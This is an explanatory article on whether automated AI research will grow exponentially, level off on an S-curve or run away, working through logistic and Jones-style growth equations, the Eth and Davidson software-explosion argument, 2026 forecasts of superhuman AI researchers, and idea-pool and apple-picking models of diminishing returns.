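# S-shaped or exponential growth in automated research: whether and when AI systems that generate ideas level off

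## Exponential, S-shaped and runaway growth in research

Automated research is research in which AI systems propose, run and judge most of the experiments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a trial that comes close. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude model worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of a performance gap that a team could close. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of it in roughly a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing power. However, humans had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. By Anthropic's own count, Claude still "leads" only 26 percent of the company's AI research and development,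 as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

When AI systems do research on AI itself, their work yields better systems, which then do more research. The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965, writing that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines". Parts of the loop already operate. The evaluator METR studied how much AI speeds up work at Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, interprets it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) to mean that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI is probably most of the reason the faster pace has lasted. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found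 most informative, so outsiders cannot retrace the argument.

The dispute is over which growth curve this loop will follow in the coming years. Let A stand for software efficiency, the amount of AI capability or AI labour that one unit of computing power yields. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) separates two kinds of gain. A system of given ability may come to need less computing power to run, so that the same chips can run more artificial researchers, or less to train, so that the same chips can produce a more capable system. The rate at which A rises, for instance per year, is written dA/dt. A growth law is a rule that gives this rate for every level of A.

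### Three growth laws

The simplest rule makes the speed proportional to the level:

dA/dt = kA

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which equals k at all times. Growth at a constant percentage rate is exponential, and it compounds like bank interest. Starting from a level A₀, it gives A(t) = A₀·e^(kt), with a constant doubling time of about 0.69/k.

Suppose now that A cannot pass some ceiling K. Multiply the exponential rule by the fraction of the room that is still left:

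dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

While A is tiny next to K, the bracket is close to 1 and the growth looks exponential. As A nears K the bracket shrinks to zero and growth dies away. To solve the equation, collect everything that contains A on one side, which gives dA/A + dA/(K − A) = k·dt, and add up both sides over time. It turns out that the ratio of ground covered to ground remaining, A/(K − A), grows exponentially from beginning to end. Solving that for A gives the logistic curve, or S-curve:

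A(t) = K / (1 + ((K − A₀)/A₀)·e^(−kt))

The curve is steepest at A = K/2, because its speed, kA − kA²/K, is a parabola that is zero at A = 0 and A = K and peaks halfway between them. Yearly additions grow until this inflection point and shrink after it. The Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst devised the curve between 1838 and 1847 for human populations. *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion* (Vitanov and Ausloos, 2012) recommends it for a large class of growth processes and also covers a model of the growth of discoveries and inventions.

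For runaway growth, raise A to a power above 1:

dA/dt = kA^p, with p > 1

The percentage growth rate is now kA^(p−1), so it rises as A rises. Solving the equation the same way shows that 1/A^(p−1) falls in a straight line and reaches zero on a definite date, when A becomes infinite. This is called hyperbolic growth. With p = 1.2, for example, each doubling takes 13 percent less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite number of years.

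Here are the three laws from the same start, A = 1, with k set so that the exponential doubles once a year:

| Year | Exponential | Logistic (K = 100) | Hyperbolic (p = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.5 | 14.7 |
| 4 | 16 | 13.9 | 57 |
| 5 | 32 | 24.4 | 368 |
| 6 | 64 | 39.3 | 7,400 |
| 7 | 128 | 56.4 | 44 million |
| 8 | 256 | 72.1 | none: infinite at year 7.2 |
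| 12 | 4,096 | 97.6 | none |

The logistic column passes its inflection point between years 6 and 7. Up to year 3, it is within 7 percent of the exponential, a difference that would be easy to miss with rough measurements.

We need not take the infinity literally, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is unsure whether anyone in the field does. Researchers usually believe the formula stops matching reality before the date when it reaches infinity, though it may fit well over an enormous range of capability until then. Ord also points out that a shrinking doubling time is not enough to make growth hyperbolic. For example, under the rule dA/dt = kA·log(A), the growth rate rises forever, but A stays finite on every date.

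### Four shapes that people confuse

Someone who hears that research is "slowing down" or "hitting a plateau" could picture any of several curves, and they have different consequences.

Growth can be slower than exponential and still be fast. If A follows the square numbers (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on), each step adds more than the last, but the percentage gain falls from 300% to 125% to 78%. There is no largest square number, so this curve has no ceiling either.

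Levelling off at a ceiling means that A never passes some number K. This describes only the far end of the curve, so the early years could have any shape.

Growth along a concave curve slows from the start. An engineer who cleans up a neglected program gains the most in the first week, because the worst mistakes are easy to see, and less every week after. If each week she closes the same fraction of the gap between the program's performance A and its ceiling K, then dA/dt = c(K − A), and A approaches K without ever growing exponentially. But some concave curves have no ceiling. The logarithm of time, for example, slows from the start but eventually passes every level.

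In the first half of a true S-curve, gains build on earlier gains. Growth then passes an inflection point and levels off at a ceiling. In automated research, the feedback loop produces the first half. If progress slows from the start, the loop either has not taken hold or is too weak to detect. Shrinking returns on a single project are therefore poor evidence that the whole field is on an S-curve, since the project may just be a program that one engineer had neglected.

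The shape of growth can also depend on the measure used. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the usual rating of players. Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength based on the odds of winning, and on that measure the same programs have improved exponentially. He also compares two measures of reliability. The average time between a system's failures can grow towards infinity, while its percentage of right answers can only rise to 100. A test score with a maximum must eventually flatten, even if the ability it measures keeps improving.

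### How research effort turns into progress

None of the three laws has researchers in it. The standard equation that does comes from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 for the growth of technology in whole economies. Several recent models of automated research start from it:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

Take the engineers of a car maker who want more kilometres from a litre of fuel.

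- **A** is the level reached so far, here the kilometres per litre.
- **L** is research effort, the number of engineers on the job.
- **δ** (delta) is how productive each engineer is. A good wind tunnel raises it.
- **λ** (lambda) is the duplication exponent. Engineers who work at the same time sit in meetings and try the same fix twice. If λ is 1, twice the staff makes twice the progress; if λ is 0.5, doubling the progress takes four times the staff. Cotra draws the same contrast when she separates a team of ten from one researcher who lives through ten days for every day outside. The team gets less done.
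- **β** (beta) is the difficulty exponent. The first engineers replace a badly shaped bonnet, and their successors fight over a fraction of a percent.

The effect of β is easiest to see after dividing by A, which gives the percentage growth rate as δ·L^λ·A^(−β), the form used in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*. If L stays fixed, this rate halves each time A doubles when β is 1, and each time A quadruples when β is 0.5.

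Now hold the number of engineers fixed. The equation then has an exact solution, in which A^β rises in a straight line:

A^β = A₀^β + β·δ·L^λ·t

A straight line that keeps rising eventually passes every level, so A does too, but each doubling takes 2^β times as long as the one before. That is 1.4 times as long for β = 0.5, twice as long for β = 1 and four times as long for β = 2. If A starts growing at the same speed as in the table's exponential column and β = 0.5, it reaches 100 in year 26 and 1,000 in year 88. With β = 1, it doesn't reach 100 until year 143. In the logistic column, A never reaches 100.

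For any β above zero, a team of fixed size cannot sustain exponential growth, but growth never stops. If β is below 1, yearly gains keep increasing, as they do in the sequence of square numbers. If β is exactly 1, yearly gains are constant, and if it is above 1, they shrink from the start. No value of β produces an S-curve, because the Jones equation assumes diminishing returns but not a ceiling, which is a separate assumption.

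Research may still have a ceiling. A real engine cannot turn more than 100 percent of its fuel's energy into motion, but in the equation A can grow past that point. Ord calls the missing ceiling a by-product of the simple power-law form; slightly more flexible equations readily produce ceilings. Anyone who forecasts an S-curve therefore has to name something that sets the ceiling K, such as a finite pool of ideas, because ideas becoming harder to find does not by itself imply a ceiling.

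In Jones's account, technology has kept growing at a fairly steady rate because the number of researchers has kept growing. The percentage growth rate δ·L^λ·A^(−β) stays constant only if L^λ grows as fast as A^β. If research effort grows by n percent a year, A eventually grows by (λ/β)·n percent a year. The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research, r. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the growth of research effort between 1930 and 2015 at 4.3 percent a year. If r were one third, that would sustain technological growth of about 1.4 percent a year. Cotra gives a similar account of AI companies before automation, where steady hiring and more computing power made up for each further improvement taking more work.

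Once AI systems do all the research, research effort, L, equals the stock of computing power, C, times software efficiency, A, rather than the number of researchers. Substituting L = C·A into the Jones equation changes the power on A to 1 + λ − β. With C held constant, growth is then hyperbolic if λ exceeds β and exponential if the two are equal. If β is larger, the growth rate falls over time, though A again has no ceiling.

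### Three views

One view is that the extra AI labour outruns the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so automated research speeds up. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration implies superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Another view is that the present rise is the lower half of an S-curve that will soon start to flatten. Anthropic describes such a future, in which more data and computing power cannot produce the judgement of a great researcher, or chips and electricity run short, though the company thinks it unlikely. Ord describes a third possibility, in which research accelerates, then grows at a fast but steady rate, and later levels off, perhaps at a very high level. Much of the disagreement is about quantities, above all how λ compares with β. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds the speed at which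 AI takes over research tasks, which people can observe today, whereas earlier models assumed full automation. Research also needs computing power for experiments and somebody to choose the problems and check the results, so a shortage of chips or people could hold up the extra AI labour. It is also unclear whether an AI system that receives nothing new from outside will eventually find every idea it can. Measurements of AI progress might settle some of this, if the record is long enough to tell an exponential from the first half of an S-curve.

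## The case that automated research will speed up

In the Jones equation, a team of fixed size slows down because each improvement is harder to find than the last. But a team of AI researchers can grow through its own work. When it makes AI software twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many researchers, who then work on the next doubling. Whether progress speeds up depends on whether the amount of research labour grows faster than the difficulty of finding the remaining ideas.

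### The threshold at r = 1

Suppose that AI systems do all the research and that the stock of computing power, C, stays fixed. With research effort L = C·A, the percentage growth rate in the Jones equation becomes

growth rate = δ·(C·A)^λ·A^(−β) = δ·C^λ·A^(λ−β)

Only A changes over time, so the growth rate rises with A exactly when the exponent λ − β is positive. Progress therefore accelerates when the returns to research, r = λ/β, exceed 1. A one-off purchase of chips would raise the growth rate at every level of A, but it could not turn a slowdown into an acceleration.

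If λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 and the first doubling of A takes 6 months, twice as many AI researchers are then at work. Some of them duplicate each other's efforts, so together they do only 2^0.6, or 1.52, times as much useful work. Each further percentage gain has also become 2^0.5, or 1.41, times as hard. The second doubling therefore takes 2^0.5/2^0.6, or 0.933, times as long as the first, and each later doubling is shorter than the one before by the same ratio. The doubling times add up to 0.5/(1 − 0.933), or about 7.5 years, at which point A becomes infinite in the formula.

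Other values of β, with the same λ and the same first doubling, give very different futures:

| β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | A after 1 year | A after 2 years | A after 5 years | Formula diverges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.81 | 4.8 | 103 | none | after 2.7 years |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.93 | 4.2 | 23 | 65,000 | after 7.5 years |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 1,024 | never |
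| 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.15 | 3.7 | 10 | 95 | never |

After one year the four cases are still close together. After five years, the cases in the two middle rows differ by a factor of more than 60, although their difficulty exponents differ by only 0.1.

The dates in the last column are not forecasts, as with any hyperbolic curve. In the top row, the 26th doubling takes about one day, and by then software is already 33 million times as efficient as at the start. A physical limit, the time it takes to run an experiment, or something else will have broken the pattern before that.

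### The argument of Eth and Davidson

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research group Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that a software intelligence explosion is a serious possibility. This is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress with computing hardware held fixed. They hold hardware fixed because sceptics often object that chip factories take years to build, and the case is stronger if it needs no new factories.

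In a toy model, one AI researcher runs on a fixed set of chips and writes one paper a month. The first two papers hold enough ideas to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish it in 1.5 months. The one after takes 4.5 papers, which four researchers write in a little over a month. Each doubling takes 75 percent as long as the one before, and the formula gives an infinite number of researchers after 8 months. But if the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the number of papers needed exactly doubles each time, from two to four to eight, every doubling takes two months.

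Ideas get harder to find in all three cases, so diminishing returns alone don't refute the argument. They refute it only if each doubling of efficiency takes more than twice as much work as the last.

The toy model assumes that AI researchers don't duplicate each other's work, so two write exactly twice as many papers as one (λ = 1). A lower λ leaves the threshold at r = 1, but growth speeds up more gradually above it and slows down more gradually below it. If r = 2 and the first doubling takes 6 months, the formula diverges after 1.7 years with λ = 1 and after 2.7 years with λ = 0.6.

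Authors use the letter r for two different things. Eth and Davidson define r as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, which corresponds to λ/β. Ord's r is 1 + λ − β, the exponent on A in the equation for dA/dt. Both have their threshold at 1, but their values generally differ otherwise. In the top row of the table above, for example, λ/β is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.3, so a reader who confused them would badly misjudge the speed.

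Real software progress is broader than the toy model because AI systems also gain new abilities. Eth and Davidson count such a gain as one doubling if it raises the AI systems' total cognitive output as much as doubling their efficiency would. They think gains in capability have mattered more than gains in efficiency. Developers were much more excited by OpenAI's move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which could do more, than by GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly did the same work at lower cost. If Eth and Davidson are right, studies that track only efficiency understate r.

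Eth and Davidson also expect a jump in speed before any acceleration begins. Training a leading model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so when training ends, a company can use the same chips to run many copies. In early 2025 the number was probably hundreds of thousands, and they expected many millions within a few years. They estimated that software efficiency was doubling about every six months, and they guess that this much extra labour could cut the doubling time to a month or two. However, the first AI systems able to replace researchers may need a lot of computation to run. If a system needs thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts, and the jump would come later, once efficiency had improved.

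The jump does not depend on r, so even a fizzle could be dramatic. If the doubling time is one month when AI takes over all the research, and we ignore duplication, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days with r = 0.7. All five doublings together take a little under a year and make software about 30 times better. Eth and Davidson very roughly compare this to the yearly progress of the best AI systems in early 2025 from software, hardware and spending combined. With r = 3, the four doublings after the first month take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. It would be hard to tell the two cases apart in the first few weeks.

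Steady exponential growth looks like a fluke in this model, since it needs r to equal 1. Eth and Davidson suggest that people might still hold growth near a constant rate by putting up barriers when AI progress felt too fast and taking them down when it felt too slow. Governments did something similar during the COVID pandemic, tightening restrictions when cases rose and relaxing them when cases fell.

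### Fixed chips and slow training runs

Eth and Davidson take seriously two objections to their own argument. The first is that past software gains came while computing power was growing fast, and researchers used that power to test their ideas. If these experiments produced most of the gains, adding a lot of AI labour without more chips will achieve little.

They reply that better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. Once a laptop can train a model that used to need a data centre, anyone with a laptop can run the experiment. Small experiments can also stand in for large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. And abundant AI labour could remove bugs before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear. Still, they accept that returns may diminish faster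 than in the past if hardware is fixed, because each new scale of computing power used to bring its own easy discoveries. Largely for this reason, they lower their guess for r from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2, a range that includes both slowing progress and explosive growth.

The second objection concerns generation time, which is how long it takes to get from one AI system to the improved system it helps build. Training a leading model can take months. If every generation needs that much training, and each can improve on its predecessor by only a limited amount, software cannot double every few days, whatever the value of r.

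Eth and Davidson answer that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. With a 30-fold gain in training efficiency, developers could finish a run in a third of the time and still train the model with the equivalent of ten times as much computing power. If every run is shorter than the last, the time per generation shrinks towards zero. Developers might also improve systems without retraining them, for instance through better prompts and tools. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it. However, efficiency used to shorten runs can't also be used to make systems more capable, so each generation is a smaller step than it could have been.

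In practice, hardware would improve too. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) adds two more loops, one in which AI systems design better chips and another in which AI and robots build more chips and chip factories. The note gives the software loop about a 50 percent chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, chip design about 65 percent and chip production about 80 percent. In its simplified model, the r values of loops that run together add up, so software with r = 0.7 would slow down alone but could still contribute to acceleration in combination with other loops. The note puts the chance of acceleration at about 75 percent for software and chip design combined and 90 percent for all three loops. The authors call these estimates very rough guesses, and the estimates leave out regulation and other human obstacles. The additional loops are also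 slower, because factories take time to build.

Forethought cites human population growth as a precedent. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million and 660 years to double again. Later doublings took 140, 60 and 40 years. More people meant more farmers, and also more people to invent better ways of farming. The precedent shows that such a feedback loop can accelerate for a long time, with no fixed date on which it must stop. The acceleration ended in the 1960s, and growth has slowed since, mainly because people chose to have fewer children, which nobody could have predicted from the earlier doubling times.

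### What has to hold

The derivation sets L equal to C·A, which holds only if AI systems can do every task in research, including choosing the problems and judging the results. If people must still do some of the work, they become the slowest step, and further copies of the AI add less and less. The news site The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Partial automation can still speed up research, since people can concentrate on the tasks that remain, but the growth rate will not follow the formula above.

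It also assumes that r stays constant. Eth and Davidson defend this by analogy. In industries from shipbuilding to solar panels, each doubling of cumulative production has cut costs by a roughly constant percentage, sometimes for decades. They also cite the economy's steady growth as research effort rose, which Jones explained with a constant r. They admit that this evidence is indirect and that the assumption is one of the likelier places for an error that would overturn their analysis. The analogy is weakest at the speed the argument requires, because shipbuilders took decades over their doublings, whereas AI researchers in an explosion would go through as many in months.

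Finally, any ceiling must lie far above the first AI systems that can automate research. At a ceiling, r is zero because more effort yields nothing further. Proponents of the argument agree that a ceiling exists, and Forethought describes accelerating growth as "always just one part of an s-curve". They expect the ceiling to be high enough, partly because humans are unlikely to be the most intelligent beings possible. If it lies just above those first systems instead, r could drop below 1 before research had sped up much.

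### The share of research that Claude leads

None of these conditions has been tested directly, because no company has automated all of its research. The closest public measure comes from Anthropic, which in September 2026 began regularly publishing figures on how much of its research AI carries out, how well people oversee the AI agents, and where the computing power goes. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* explains that Anthropic publishes these figures because the public cannot otherwise see how fast AI is building its successors.

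Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development in August, up from 1 percent in March, according to the Reuters report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, 2026). Anthropic measured this on a scale from Epoch AI, an independent research organisation. AI worked with people on more than 90 percent of the research, and about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time. Claude did not operate fully autonomously in any part of the work that Anthropic measured.

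For those who expect a speed-up, the rise matters more than the level. The share of the work led by AI rose from almost nothing to a quarter in five months, and full automation seems much nearer than it did in the spring. But the share has a maximum, and it doesn't measure speed. People still lead the other three quarters of the work, which could set the pace. The figures are evidence about when the loop might close, but not about the size of λ or β.

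### The forecasts of November 2026

The most prominent recent forecast of a speed-up comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research during 2027. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses two milestones. A superhuman AI researcher is roughly an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. A top-expert-dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. All the forecasters now think the first will likely arrive in 2027, and they give the second a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. The forecast for 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by a substantial amount.

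Less than three months earlier Daniel Kokotajlo, the member of the group who expected the fastest progress, had given only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The biggest single reason for the change was METR's assessment of Anthropic. From it, the forecasters calculate that AI help alone has made AI progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given a speed-up that large by November 2026 less than a 4 percent chance. They then dated the superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

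| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste (its skill at choosing what to try) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work, as an exponential | mid-2028 |
| Extend the levels of automation that Anthropic published | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up that comes with each added point of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
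| A toy model by Davidson, if software alone can sustain an explosion | some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them rely on the same assessment of one company. But most of the simple methods do not assume r > 1. They extend a recent trend and leave out the further acceleration that automation might cause. Someone who doubts that research will enter runaway growth could therefore still accept a date of 2027 or 2028 for the superhuman researcher. The value of r mainly affects how quickly that researcher would then produce an AI that beats experts at everything else.

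The group has moved its dates in both directions before. In December 2025, the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, partly because the group now expected less help from AI before full automation. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace the scenario had predicted, a figure later revised to 75 percent. Then, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated coding up from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecasters deserve credit for revising their dates, but swings of years within a few months suggest that any single date needs wide error bars. Lifland and colleagues rushed out the latest update because they thought it urgent, and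 they could not firmly explain why their model had missed the speed-up.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely endorsed METR's findings but later grew doubtful. He suspects that Anthropic gave its researchers more computing power for experiments as AI made them more productive, which would explain part of the faster progress without extra help from AI. He also distrusts the staff reports. In informal polls at Anthropic, reported speed-ups reached 12-fold. Tadepalli calculates that even a 7-fold speed-up would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers to losing its best AI models. This figure fits λ = 0.5, at which researchers who work 7 times as fast are worth 49 times as many people. OpenAI asked its researchers how much headcount they would give up to use its latest models instead of the older GPT-5.2, and the median answer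 was 40 percent. By the same arithmetic, that is a speed-up of about 1.3-fold. The two companies asked different questions about different models, but the gap between 12 and 1.3 is so wide that the self-reports are weak evidence.

Tadepalli's other objection concerns the step from the first milestone to the second. An AI system that excels at AI research may still lack data on law, medicine or management, and gathering those data could take time that software research can't shorten. METR's assessment covered only AI research at one company, so it provides no evidence either way about this step. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, is closer to the forecasters. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, and he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, provided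 nobody slows development.

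## The case that automated research will level off soon

The argument for a speed-up fails if there is a ceiling just above the first AI systems that can automate research. People who expect research to level off soon must explain what would cause this and why it would happen so early. Past technologies have leveled off for different reasons, some of which apply much better than others to research done by AI.

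### How a new technology spreads

American seed companies began selling hybrid corn on a large scale in the early 1930s. It yielded about 15 to 20 percent more than ordinary corn, but farmers took years to switch. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted a logistic curve to its use in each state and crop district, describing each curve by its starting date, speed and ceiling. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) showed that profit explained much of the variation. Iowa's farmers switched faster than Alabama's because the same percentage gain meant more extra bushels on better land. By 1959 hybrids covered nearly all the corn land in most of the Corn Belt, but only 30 to 60 percent in the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, where they were unprofitable on poor, dry fields.

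The S-shape can come from imitation. Suppose K farmers could use hybrids, N already do, and farmers learn about them from neighbours. There are N(K − N) possible pairs of a user and a non-user, so in the word-of-mouth model that Vitanov and Ausloos describe, use spreads at the rate

dN/dt = bN(K − N)

This is the logistic equation with k = bK. If all the farmers heard about hybrids on the radio instead, the rate would be a(K − N), and the curve would be steepest on the first day. Much the same mathematics applies when a new product displaces an old one. Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, found that a simple model of such replacements fitted a wide variety of cases very well.

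The use of AI inside research companies should follow an S-shaped curve, since AI cannot lead more than 100 percent of the research. Suppose research moves three times as fast once AI leads all of it. Software efficiency would grow faster as AI's share rose, then keep doubling at a steady rate, three times as often as before. Full adoption would therefore end one source of acceleration, but it would not stop progress.

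A good logistic fit is also weak evidence about causes. Modis (2007) recalls Cesare Marchetti, who had fitted many such curves, joking that "anything that begins and ends an existence will fit a logistic." Spinrad, in *A Generalized Model for Market Substitution*, accepted that new products replace old ones along a logistic curve but thought the theory behind the curve was not well established.

### When performance nears a limit

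Some technologies stop improving because they reach a physical or mathematical limit. For sorting a list, we know the limit exactly. A program that sorts a million items by comparing two at a time needs at least 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, which dates from 1945, never needs more than 19 million, so the eighty years of research since then could have reduced that number by at most about 3 percent.

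However, this limit applies only to programs that sort by comparison, not to those that sort numbers by their digits. New methods can sometimes ease limits of cost too. The astronomer Ekers writes in *Big and Small* that exponential growth must eventually hit a ceiling of cost or resources, but that technical innovation sometimes raises that ceiling. In radio astronomy, he expected help from cheap, mass-produced components and digital signal processing.

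Nobody has worked out a comparable minimum for the computing power needed to train an AI system of a given ability. A minimum surely exists, since every program needs some computation, but nobody has calculated that today's systems are close to it.

### A growing search through a finite pool

The idea pool of a group of researchers is the set of ideas they could find with their present knowledge, tools and ability. Suppose it holds K ideas, of which they have found A. If they search more or less at random, nearly everything they find at first is new. Once they know 90 percent of the ideas, nine finds in ten are repeats. With S searchers who each make c finds a year, new ideas arrive at the rate

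dA/dt = c·S·(1 − A/K)

If S is fixed, progress slows from the start, as it does for an engineer cleaning up a neglected program. An S-curve needs the number of searchers to grow with the number of finds. In a human field, discoveries attract students and grants. In automated research, more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Setting S = s·A gives

dA/dt = c·s·A·(1 − A/K)

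which is the logistic equation with k = c·s. It is also the Jones equation for fully automated research with λ and β both equal to 1, multiplied by the share of ideas left.

On a logistic curve, the number of discoveries per year peaks at the inflection point, when the cumulative total can only double once more, so a record year is not evidence that many discoveries remain.

Vitanov and Ausloos also describe Daley's model, in which next year's papers are proportional to this year's papers times the number of subproblems still unsolved. If a field has 1,000 subproblems, 10 papers in the first year and output that nearly doubles at first, the yearly counts are 10, 20, 38, 72, 123, 182, 202, 143, 60, 18, 5 and 1. Once fewer than 500 subproblems remain, each paper leads on average to less than one new paper, so output falls and research stops with about 126 subproblems unsolved. A company that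 assigned AI agents to topics according to each topic's recent results could abandon a topic too early in the same way.

Real research fields rise and fall like this. Campani and Vaglio (2014), in *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact*, counted papers on organic light-emitting diodes, a display technology. Research took off around 1990, and the yearly number of papers later peaked. They found similar peaks for several other topics in materials physics, with output usually falling somewhat faster than it had risen. But paper counts don't show whether a field has run out of ideas or gone out of fashion. The number of papers on graphene was also still growing exponentially when those fields were past their peaks.

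### Price's forecast for science

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price applied the logistic curve to science as a whole in *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond* (1986, first published in 1963). Science had grown about 100,000-fold in three centuries, far faster than the population. A review in The New York Review of Books put trained scientific workers at about 2 percent of the labour force, so five or six more doublings would have made every worker a scientist. Price calculated that another hundredfold increase would require "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog", as quoted by Today in Science History.

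Two years later, Price (1965) reported in *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science* that the scientific literature and the number of scientists had doubled every 10 to 15 years since Newton's time. But since about 1950, growth in the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries had fallen further and further below that trend. He expected the shift from exponential growth to saturation to take about three of the old doubling times, or 30 to 45 years, however high the ceiling was.

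We can check this rule on the logistic curve, where the ratio of progress made to progress remaining grows eightfold in three doubling times. If the ratio starts at 1 to 1, halfway to the ceiling, it ends at 8 to 1, or 89 percent of the way. The result doesn't depend on the ceiling's height. For AI software that doubles in efficiency every six months, the rule gives about a year and a half from the fastest progress to near standstill.

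The record since then is mixed. Goodstein (1994), in *The Big Crunch*, extended Price's line for scientific journals and got one million by 2000, but the actual number was about 40,000. That may exaggerate the shortfall, because Price's early figures counted journals founded, and many journals soon stop publishing. Wagner and Kim, in *The Price of Big Science*, found that publications still appeared to be growing exponentially, contrary to Price's prediction.

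Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, compared exponential and logistic curves on four databases of publications, the longest reaching back to the 17th century. A single exponential, with growth of 4.1 percent a year and a doubling time of 17.3 years, fitted the total number of publications better than a logistic curve. For the physical and technical sciences alone, the logistic curve fitted slightly better. Both curves fitted much worse than a series of four or five exponential periods with different growth rates, which the researchers linked to events such as industrialisation and the Second World War.

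Price had expected developing countries to keep the world total growing, so an old scientific nation is a fairer test of his forecast of saturation. Bornmann and colleagues found that the exponential also fitted better than the logistic for Britain. Their data run to 2016, past the 45 years Price allowed, so his forecast has done badly on this measure.

Price knew that papers are only a rough measure of ideas. He estimated that a government that wanted to double the usefulness of science would need about eight times as many workers, which corresponds to an r of one third in the Jones model. His ceiling also came from a shortage of people and money, and automated research would ease the shortage of people. For AI systems doing research, the equivalent shortage would be of chips and electricity.

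### The apple-picking model

The most detailed model of how AI agents could run out of easy ideas comes from two researchers at METR, Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*. Improvements hang on a tree. A human can reach all of them, slowly. An agent searches quickly and cheaply but can reach only the lower part of the tree. The agent's reach, h, is the share of all possible improvements that it can find at all, however long it runs. The share of apples still on the tree is

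apples left = h·e^(−ux − vy) + (1 − h)·e^(−ux)

where x is the money spent on humans and y the money spent on agents. The speeds u and v give the fraction of the remaining apples within reach that each picks per unit of money. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only humans can.

Suppose the agents can reach only the lowest 40 percent of the apples on the tree, so h = 0.4. A month's pay buys a human who picks at a rate of 10 percent of the remaining apples per month. The same money buys agents that search five times as fast, at 50 percent per month, but only among the low apples. On a full tree the agents are the better buy, because they pick at a rate of 20 percent of all the apples per month (half of 40 percent), compared with the human's 10 percent.

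The agents' advantage shrinks as the low branches empty. Once they have picked a quarter of the tree's apples, only 15 percent of the original crop remains within their reach. For a month's pay they pick half of that, or 7.5 percent of the crop. The human can reach all of the remaining 75 percent and, for the same pay, picks a tenth of it, which is also 7.5 percent. After that point the human picks more for the same pay, because the agents' returns fall faster.

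| Money spent, in months of a human's pay | Picked by a human alone | Picked by agents alone | Picked by agents first, then a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 18% | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 33% | 35% | 39% |
| 8 | 55% | 39% | 59% |
| 16 | 80% | 40% | 82% |

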